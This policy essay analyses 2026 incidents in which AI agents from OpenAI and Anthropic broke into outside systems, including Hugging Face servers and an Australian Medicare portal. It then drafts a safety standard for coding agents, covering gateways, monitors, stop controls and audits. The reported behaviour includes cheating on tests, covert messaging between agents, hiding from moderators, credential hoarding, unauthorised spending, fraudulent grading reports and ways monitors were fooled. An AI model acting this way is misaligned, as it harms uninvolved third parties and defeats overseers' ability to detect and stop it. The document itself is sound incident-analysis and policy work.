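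The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, which reached five customer datasets, a database and some source code, according to Dubach's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). The company found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also got into accounts on four other public services.

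Much of this effort was pointless. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept hacking because they had read online that the test also checked how a model reached its answer, but OpenAI's version did not include that check.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after the agents had crashed an internal service, and evaluations resumed once the team had made repairs. The people leading that response did not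 know about the agents' messages. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### The Medicare portal

The second case began outside any hacking test, when OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. According to Australian parliamentary documents, summarized in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed on 19 June to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, where it read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

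OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email and three months after the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable". Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

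### Anthropic's four cases and the rest

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company's September assessment adds a fourth. All four happened in exercises that an outside testing partner built, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

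| Model | Who suffered the intrusion | Reported harm | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | A third party | Administrator access, altered settings, exposure of personal information | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and broke in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Loss of credentials, access to several hundred rows of live data, deleted records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
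| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, one of them at a security company | Theft of the security company's credentials and access to its database | Repeatedly reasoned that the internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Break-in to an online application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

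The account of the harm in the January case comes from OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of press coverage. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Meta has disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Since a government tester and a private testing firm both had such incidents, a standard that applied only to developers would not cover some of the organizations where they happen.

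OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model under test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. In another, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, a risk for any developer that plans to have one AI system check another.

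### Which rules applied

Product law can deal with some agent failures. In July several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI had supplied the model for work on people's files, so a customer can argue about what OpenAI should have foreseen. Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that broke into its servers. Nobody had put the research model on the market, so it had no intended purpose against which to assess its safety. The same problem arises with the Medicare agent and with the Claude models, which were in the kind of test that Anthropic runs before a release.

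Driverless cars are a precedent for regulating tests as well as sales. California requires a permit to test one on public roads, because a test can injure bystanders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has no provision as specific for testing an agent that might reach the internet.

The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. In the Medicare case, it took at least 29 days after recording the breach to send an email. But a report filed on time under the code might not have helped Australia. Such reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

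It is also unclear how far the code covers these cases. A breach that exposed no personal data may not count as serious. Most of the code's duties begin when a model goes on the market, which was never going to happen with the research model. But customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face incident and copied private test data into a public dataset. The code could therefore cover only part of a single incident. Meta has not signed the code, and the UK institute is not a developer.

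The deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so none applied during the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January case. This also means that a developer that searches its records thoroughly has more deadlines to meet than one that does not. Watching police and media reports, as the code calls for, could not have revealed break-ins that the victims had missed.

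Criminal law is no easier to apply. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in most countries, but usually only if a person had a certain intent or knowledge. There is no suggestion that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break into the portal, and Albanese's government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. A victim might instead sue for negligence, but it would have to prove a loss and show what precautions a careful developer would have taken, and no agreed standard sets out those precautions. The White House accord that six companies signed in September asks them to prevent their models from hacking, but creates no legal duty.

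*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, the California law on developers' safety frameworks, as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The paper says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

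### Between a faulty product and a takeover

Scenarios in which an AI system seizes power are at the other extreme from product law. They assume that the system pursues control as a lasting goal and resists people's attempts to stop it. The reports from 2026 do not establish that any agent had such a goal. The damage was also far below the level that most safety frameworks address. Those frameworks set their thresholds by whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and a model well below such a threshold can still break into a statistics portal.

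Harmful autonomous action falls into the gap between the two. An agent, without being told to, does damage or enters a system without permission, but the result falls short of a catastrophe. This often happens inside the developer's organization, before there is a product to regulate. The people at risk are mostly third parties, who have no contract with the developer and may not know the agent exists.

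How serious this gap is depends on what kind of event these incidents were. One view is that they were ordinary security failures. Anthropic's July report describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). Its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and got out through a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. On this view, developers should isolate their tests and monitor them in real time, and existing law on negligence and data breaches can handle the rest.

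Anthropic has since withdrawn its original diagnosis from July, which accepted the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Its researchers later replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. As they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself originally, carried on in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models.

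This matters for a standard because isolation would have prevented the harm without correcting the behaviour. Most misconfigured programs with an open connection do nothing with it, but Mythos 5 tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could register an email address and publish malicious software. The Medicare agent's behaviour is even harder to explain as a failure of isolation, because its task was to do research on the internet. Anthropic considers its own models unlikely to behave this way when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, but OpenAI's agent did so while researching public spending.

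OpenAI takes a darker view of the Hugging Face incident, calling it a "warning shot" about loss of control. After staff wiped the agents' messages, the agents found another way to communicate. They divided up the work, and some began collecting credentials and access that would be useful to the group, whether or not these helped with their own tasks. AI risk theorists have long predicted this, since access and resources are useful for almost any goal. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead after another posted "GO". In a separate case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. When moderators deleted the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others and the agents tried to hide, according to researchers cited by Fortune (2026).

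OpenAI's findings also support a less alarming explanation. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training that rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and to teamwork training that carried over into tasks where agents were supposed to work alone. The agents were poorly coordinated and blocked each other's work. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In its own cases, Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goal beyond the assigned task.

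Much of this disagreement depends on what "control" means. If it means that the operator can see what its agents are doing and stop them, OpenAI lost control for several days in July, and this did not require the agents to have lasting goals. If losing control means that people cannot regain it, OpenAI did not lose control, since it began shutting down the runs on the day its staff investigated.

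OpenAI has moved towards a third position, that these incidents form a separate class and need their own standard. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developers did not want, largely as a research question. It treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It saw the wiki case as another research finding, and the public learned of it from outsiders. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI thinks the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

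The argument for a separate class is that current rules depend on what a company sold, who was harmed or how large the harm was, so they put incidents with the same origin into different categories. A rule based on the origin, an agent exceeding its permissions, would cover the wiki, the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. It could also cover near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May, before anyone outside had been harmed.

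This position warrants some suspicion. The Next Web points out that OpenAI said there was no clear standard even though it had signed a code with reporting deadlines. A new category could also make it easier to report, in milder terms, an incident that the victim experiences as a break-in. The wiki's moderators, for example, had to delete pages whether the cause was misalignment or malice.

A separate standard is justified if it adds to the existing duties without replacing any. Security practice already supplies many of the safeguards but does not establish who must apply them to a model that nobody has sold. Thresholds designed for catastrophes would not have applied to most of these cases. A standard for this gap could require developers to isolate tests, stop a run when an alarm sounds, and, by a fixed deadline, notify anyone affected. None of these duties depends on settling whether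 the agents were showing early signs of something worse.

### What the case reports can prove

These reports prove that such incidents happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, because the public mostly sees the cases that companies looked for, found and chose to publish. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that has never searched may have nothing to report. The wiki case became public because outside researchers found it. Ten days after that story appeared, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

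*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's own model documentation and three from an OpenAI blog post. That distribution probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave, so comparing companies by their number of cases would penalise openness. METR also notes that public accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident with confidence.

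To calculate a rate, someone outside the company needs to know how many runs there were. Anthropic has published two totals. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. A standards committee would want to know how likely a model is to attack an outsider when it has a hard task and an open connection, and neither rate measures that. OpenAI has described its review as spanning "billions" of runs, which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

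The counts also depend on how well the search worked. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the January incident. In the second, an automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them, so a model from the same family as those under investigation did most of the reading. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Such searches may therefore be worst at finding incidents where the model's reasoning justifies its actions most convincingly.

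Reports are even weaker evidence of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides possible causes into the system's design and training, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in its perception, reasoning or actions. Identifying the cause of an incident requires activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools, and outsiders seldom have all of these. Even the developer may be unable to identify the cause. Anthropic, for example, searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

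Experiments can help, but only to a degree. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the result does not establish what they would do to a real company. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident, so the monitoring would probably do less well against an agent that misbehaved in a new way.

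## A draft standard for a coding agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It says that risks from AI now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It does not want to impose requirements on developers.

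Drafting a standard for a single product helps show how much such a standard could specify today. This draft covers a hypothetical coding agent that edits files, runs commands and uses the internet. The developer's staff use the agent for research, and the developer also sells it to programmers. Staff and customers together give it ten million tasks a day. The draft has eleven clauses, and all the numbers in them are illustrative.

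### When the standard begins to apply

> *1. Scope.* This standard applies to the developer, and to anyone else who runs the agent with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get. The clauses on permissions, stopping, weights, logging and signatures apply as soon as any version of the model can run code or send network traffic, including during training. The developer must meet the other clauses before its staff use the agent for ordinary work.

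The standard would need to apply before a coding agent goes on sale. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes starting even earlier. It would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

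The clause also covers outside testers. AISI can switch off a model's built-in filters when it tests for dangerous abilities, and its own agents attacked real targets during such a test in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's conclusion that harm may arise from agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting".

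Starting in two stages avoids a problem with the Future of Life Institute's tiers, which require a developer to classify a system before anyone can measure what it can do. Isolation and logging do not depend on that measurement. As evidence for this clause, an auditor can compare the access logs with a dated record of when the training software first gave the model a tool.

### Capabilities and hazards

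> *2. Capability thresholds.* Before using the agent internally, and every three months after that, the developer must test whether it can break out of a standard isolated environment and whether it can complete a simulated attack on a company network without help. The tests must allow at least as much computing per task as any user can buy. A version that succeeds at either in more than 1 attempt in 100 is "high-capability". It may run only behind two separate barriers, and the developer must suspend its use until both are in place.

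This clause comes from developers' own policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these include commitments to halt deployment or development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are in place. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes tests for a wider range of abilities, including help with biological and nuclear weapons. The draft uses only two abilities because they largely determine whether a coding agent can escape its restraints and then do damage.

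Suitable tests exist. AISI released a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March 2026, and that spring it reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. The strongest agents would therefore probably count as high-capability as soon as the standard took effect. The standard includes a requirement on computing because AISI also found that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable an agent appears. Without this requirement, a developer could keep its agent below the threshold by ending each attempt early. As evidence, the developer would supply complete transcripts, the number of attempts and the computing allowed for each.

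> *3. Hazards.* The developer must list the ways the agent could cause harm, link each to a safeguard and a test, and search its logs every month for harms missing from the list.

A first version of the list might read as follows.

| Hazard | Example | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the user's work | Deletes a database | The agent works on a copy |
| Misuse of credentials | Finds a password in a file and uses it | Passwords that expire with the task |
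| Intrusion | Breaks into another organisation's server | A gateway that blocks unlisted addresses |
| Harmful code | Publishes a malicious software package | No ability to publish without approval |
| Hijacking | Obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Approval for sensitive actions |
| Evasion of oversight | Edits the record of what it did | Logs on a machine the agent cannot alter |
| Unauthorised dealings | Spends money or contacts strangers | No access to payments or email by default |
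| Misuse by a customer | Writes ransomware on request | Refusal training and account checks |

Much of this comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Examples include unauthorised payments and contact with outsiders. It excludes hijacking, because an attacker did instruct the agent. That distinction helps an engineer find the cause, but it makes no difference to the owner of a damaged server, so the draft includes hijacking too.

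An auditor can check that each listed hazard has a safeguard and a test. The standard requires the monthly search for hazards missing from the list because no auditor can check that the list is complete.

### How often is too often

> *4. Tolerable frequency.* Harm from the agent must stay within the limit for its severity.

| Severity | Example | Illustrative limit | Equivalent at ten million tasks a day |
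|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Changes a file outside its task, which the user can restore | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 a day |
| Serious | Destroys a customer's data | 1 a day | 1 in 10 million tasks |
| Severe | Enters or alters an outsider's system without permission | 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 billion tasks |
| Catastrophic | Disrupts a power grid | No figure | No figure |

The draft's structure comes from IEC 61508 and nuclear regulation, but its figures have no published source. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set up severity scoring, but the agencies leave a scale for it to future work. Unlike the present codes, the draft does not let the developer choose its own limits.

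The limit for minor harm is a share of tasks, because the users who suffer the errors also benefit from the work. The limit for severe harm applies to the whole service, because outsiders suffer that harm without getting the benefit. If their limit were also a share of tasks, a developer that doubled its sales could double its break-ins and still comply. The limit is one break-in a year rather than zero because no test could confirm zero, and a developer that had to promise zero would have a reason not to look for failures.

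The draft sets no figure for catastrophes because nobody has the failure records needed to calculate whether an agent met it. It relies instead on the restrictions on high-capability versions.

> *5. Safeguards.* The safeguards against each hazard must together keep that hazard within its limit. The developer must measure how often each safeguard fails when the current version of the agent and skilled people try to defeat it.

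Suppose simulations suggest that the agent tries to enter an outside system without permission in one task in 100,000. At 10 million tasks a day, that is 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year, and the standard allows only one a year to succeed. If the network gateway misses one attempt in 1,000, about 36 a year get through. A monitor, which is a second AI model that reads each action before it takes effect, must then miss no more than about one in 40 of those, leaving about 0.9 successful attempts a year.

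Both of these failure rates are high enough to test. By the 3/*n* rule, the gateway needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the monitor needs about 120. If the monitor misses one, it needs about 190 in total. Testing the one-a-year limit directly would take about 11 billion tasks.

The saving depends on the monitor catching attempts that defeat the gateway as often as it catches others. If attempts that look like ordinary traffic tend to fool both, the monitor might miss half of those that get past the gateway, and there would be 18 break-ins a year. More broadly, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. The gateway should therefore provide most of the protection, as it does in this example.

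A monitor also has to act in time to prevent a break-in. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming its highest-risk tests: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their surroundings. A monitor that reads the logs the next morning can shorten an incident, but it would not reduce the number of break-ins in this calculation.

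### Limits on what the agent can reach

> *6. Permissions and network access.* For each task, the agent gets only the files, tools and passwords that the task requires, and loses them when the task ends. It may connect only to listed network addresses, through a gateway that records its traffic and can block it. Agents may exchange messages only through channels that the developer has approved and monitors. The agent may not widen these limits. A customer who widens them becomes responsible for the duties in this clause.

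Computer security has long had most of these rules. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, a monitored gateway, and limits on communication between agents. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents' engineering, rates limited permissions as high severity and documentation of the agent's purpose as low.

Some existing systems would fail the clause. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports attacks on two systems that both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, use the whole file system and connect to outside networks. It also explains why permissions should depend on the task. Companies usually give employees permissions based on their jobs, but an agent chooses its actions as it works, and text from untrusted sources can influence those choices.

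A list of permissions is only part of the evidence, because the settings may not work as listed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests testing whether an agent that has taken over its own workspace can reach the internet or other internal networks, and whether it can obtain computing power that nobody granted it.

This clause would make the agent less useful. Programmers constantly download other people's software. The developer can allow this by keeping a copy of the public libraries that the agent can read but not change. Web research is harder to allow, because the agent could send information out through any site that accepts text from visitors. A developer could offer a search service that returns pages and blocks forms, though even a search query can contain a stolen password. The draft keeps the restriction despite the inconvenience, but a developer can use a longer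 list of addresses if its tests still meet the limits.

### Stopping the agent and protecting the model

> *7. Authority to stop.* When a monitor detects a possible serious or severe harm, the software must pause the run within 60 seconds. A named person on duty decides whether it resumes, and that person must not depend on the run for their own work. Customers must be able to stop their own agents at any time.

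The clause makes stopping the default. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert in June and let the evaluation continue. Under the draft, it would have stopped until somebody decided to restart it. AISI's response to its own incident is a better example. Its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and AISI says the team began a review within minutes. The team found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and stopped all related evaluations.

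Stopping the agent must also leave the system in a safe state, which is difficult if the agent is halfway through moving a database. If the agent works on a copy and replaces the original only at the end, an interruption leaves the original intact. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried on a copy first, so a person should approve them beforehand. *AgentWall* (2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and the computer and follows written rules to allow each action, refuse it or refer it to the user.

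People who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them. The developer can measure this by planting dangerous requests among the real ones and counting how many the approvers refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray display.

Unannounced drills would provide evidence that the pause works. After 300 independent drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. In some drills, testers should tell the agent to keep running, because success with a cooperative agent is weak evidence that the pause would stop one that resists.

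> *8. Security of the weights.* No account available to the agent may read the model's weight files. The servers that hold these files may send out at most one gigabyte of data a day, not counting answers to users. The developer must show that its security can withstand criminal groups and insiders.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A coding agent that works on its developer's own systems is a kind of insider. NIST, NSA and CISA advise particular attention to any channel through which agents could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

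Engineers can test the first two requirements. If the weights occupy two terabytes, an attacker limited to one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to copy them. A patient attacker might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, so the developer should also look for accounts that receive unusually large amounts of data.

The last requirement is deliberately modest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, puts the security of frontier companies at about Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. A high-capability model deserves better protection, but this would be hard to verify under a standard, because the testers a company hires can imitate a criminal gang but lack the resources of a national intelligence service.

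### Changes, records and signatures

> *9. Changes.* After any change listed in the table, the developer must repeat the tests beside it before the changed agent runs outside a test environment.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool or longer list of permitted addresses | Attempts to break out by the new route |
| New instructions or surrounding software | Simulations of how often the agent exceeds its task, and tests of the monitor |
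| More computing per task | Capability tests |
| Retrained model | All tests, including those of the gateway |
| Newly published method of attack | Tests of every safeguard it might defeat |
| Incident or near miss | Tests of every safeguard that failed |

The principle comes from IEC 61508, which requires engineers to return to whichever earlier phase a modification affects. A developer might not count allowing more computing per task as a modification, because it changes no code or weights, but AISI's results suggest that it can make the agent more capable.

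The gateway needs to be tested again after the model is retrained, even though its software hasn't changed, because its failure rate depends on who is attacking it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and a better model will find some that its predecessor missed. Measuring the separate rates takes only a few thousand trials, so a developer that retrains monthly could repeat them each time.

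> *10. Logs and incident reports.* The developer must record every command, network request, tool result and approval in a log that the agent cannot alter, and must search new entries within seven days. It must tell anyone affected within 24 hours of finding an incident, and the government within 72 hours. Every three months it must publish the number of incidents and near misses, together with the number of tasks for each type of use.

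The ten practices listed by NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying affected parties, government and the public. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems. They define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Publishing the number of tasks lets outsiders convert counts of incidents and near misses into rates.

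The seven-day search closes a gap in the EU code, where deadlines begin only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. To test this clause, an assessor could plant traces of a fake intrusion in the records and time how long the developer takes to find them. The assessor should also check that the records are complete, because the penetration testers found that agent systems did not always log the agents' internal activity.

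Customers may object to a developer keeping a record of their private code. For the version on sale, customers could keep the full log themselves and send the developer only incident reports and task counts, but those counts would be harder to verify.

> *11. Signatures.* The engineer responsible for the safeguards signs that the tests are complete. A senior executive signs that the remaining risk is within the limits. An internal auditor, who reports to the board rather than to either of them, signs that the evidence supports both statements. The signatures lapse after six months or a retraining, and the agent may not run without them.

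The precedent comes from company accounting, where American law has since 2002 required chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports, so that they cannot easily blame a subordinate for a false one. The idea that work should not continue until the documents exist comes from OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

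According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), using employees as auditors exposes fewer secrets than hiring outside contractors, but raises more doubts about the auditors' independence. The third signature, from the internal auditor, therefore supplements an outside audit and cannot replace one.

### What anyone can measure

Several clauses each contain requirements that differ greatly in how testable they are, so it is more natural to sort the draft by requirement than by clause.

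| Measurability | Requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable today | Starting date (1), minor and serious harm (4), the gateway (5), permissions (6), stopping (7), access to weights (8), repeated tests (9), logs and deadlines (10), signatures (11) | Records, drills and attempts to break the rules |
| Measurable only by proxy | Capability (2), severe harm (4), the monitor's performance in real use (5), how often the agent tries to exceed its task (5), resistance to criminals (8) | Simulations and hired attackers |
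| Not yet measurable | Whether the hazard list is complete (3), the frequency of catastrophes (4), how often safeguards fail together in rare cases (5), resistance to states (8) | None that would settle the question |

No clause requires the agent to be aligned, meaning that its behaviour and aims match what its developer intended. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers measure what a model does in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. A developer can learn from such a comparison that a new version is worse than the last, but not how often either version would carry out these attacks in real use.

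Part of the problem is that agents can learn a lot about where they are. In an experiment AISI published in April, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide its circumstances from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may also be able to recognise a test.

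In the draft, the agent's alignment affects the calculation only through the rate at which it tries to break into something, assumed to be one task in 100,000. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.9 to 9 a year. Strengthening the gateway tenfold would cancel the error, and a developer can test a gateway much more reliably than the agent's disposition. This works only for hazards that a gateway can block. If the agent writes subtly flawed code that a customer installs, no network rule will catch it, and the developer has to rely on reviewers, monitors and the proxy measurements.

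*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management. The lack of consensus is a good reason to leave the lowest row of the table without numbers. Readers might trust a made-up figure for catastrophes as much as the figures for gateways and drills.

### Whether developers would optimise the measure

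A common objection to measurable standards is that companies will improve their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. In 2015, for example, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI model may do this without anyone at the company intending it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 report. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in simulations, the model may have learned either to behave well or to recognise simulations, and its score will be the same either way.

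A developer can also mislead itself by choosing among versions. Suppose it trains ten versions of an agent, each of which misbehaves in 1% of simulated tasks, and runs 300 trials on each. The chance that any one version has no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that at least one of the ten has none is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the 3/*n* rule seems to show that it misbehaves in less than 1% of tasks, although it is no better than the other nine.

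The objection is much weaker for the measurable clauses. A developer that works hard to pass the stop drills ends up with a stop control that works, as long as the drills vary. The same is true of a gateway, provided that testers keep looking for new routes and do not repeat the old ones. The objection is strongest for the proxies, and the draft needs an additional rule for them:

> *Protection of the tests.* The developer may not train the agent on the simulations it uses as evidence, or on the verdicts of the monitor in clause 5. It must report how many versions it tested. An outside body must keep some simulations secret, run them once on the final version, and replace them afterwards.

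Running the chosen version once on new simulations corrects the error from choosing among ten, because luck in the first round does not carry over to the second. Keeping the simulations secret makes it harder to train for the test, but a model may still recognise simulations in general. The best check for that is to compare the agent's rate of misbehaviour in simulations with the rate in its logs from real work, where there are enough incidents to compare. European regulators adopted a similar check for cars, measuring emissions on public roads as well as in the laboratory.

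These protections have drawbacks. Developers cannot reproduce a secret test, so they may find it hard to contest an unfair result. The ban on training with the monitor's verdicts also removes a direct way to correct bad behaviour the monitor finds. A developer could use a second monitor for training and keep the first for evidence, but if the two work in similar ways, an agent that learns to evade the second may also evade the first.

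## How an audit of an AI developer would work

Most of the evidence for the draft standard would come from the developer, which runs the drills, keeps the logs and counts the incidents. An auditor has to establish whether that evidence is true and complete. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing" for this purpose, a rigorous outside audit based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards as well as the developer's own claims, because a company audited only against its claims could pass by claiming very little.

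### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the model it tested. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the main product while the company runs a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It may test a configuration that the developer changes a week later by adding a tool or loosening a filter. It may find every component safe when the combination is not, since a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many actions together. Or it may approve the security of the public service while the servers that hold the model's weights are poorly protected.

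The proposed audits would cover computing hardware and governance as well as models and the software around them. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could be an undisclosed training run. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge its documents. For example, the auditor could find out who wrote a risk assessment and whether that person stood to gain from an early launch.

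### Kinds of access

With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. This is roughly what a customer can do, although auditors may get higher usage limits and a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. They need that version because a model's refusal to write an attack program, for example, doesn't show whether it could write one.

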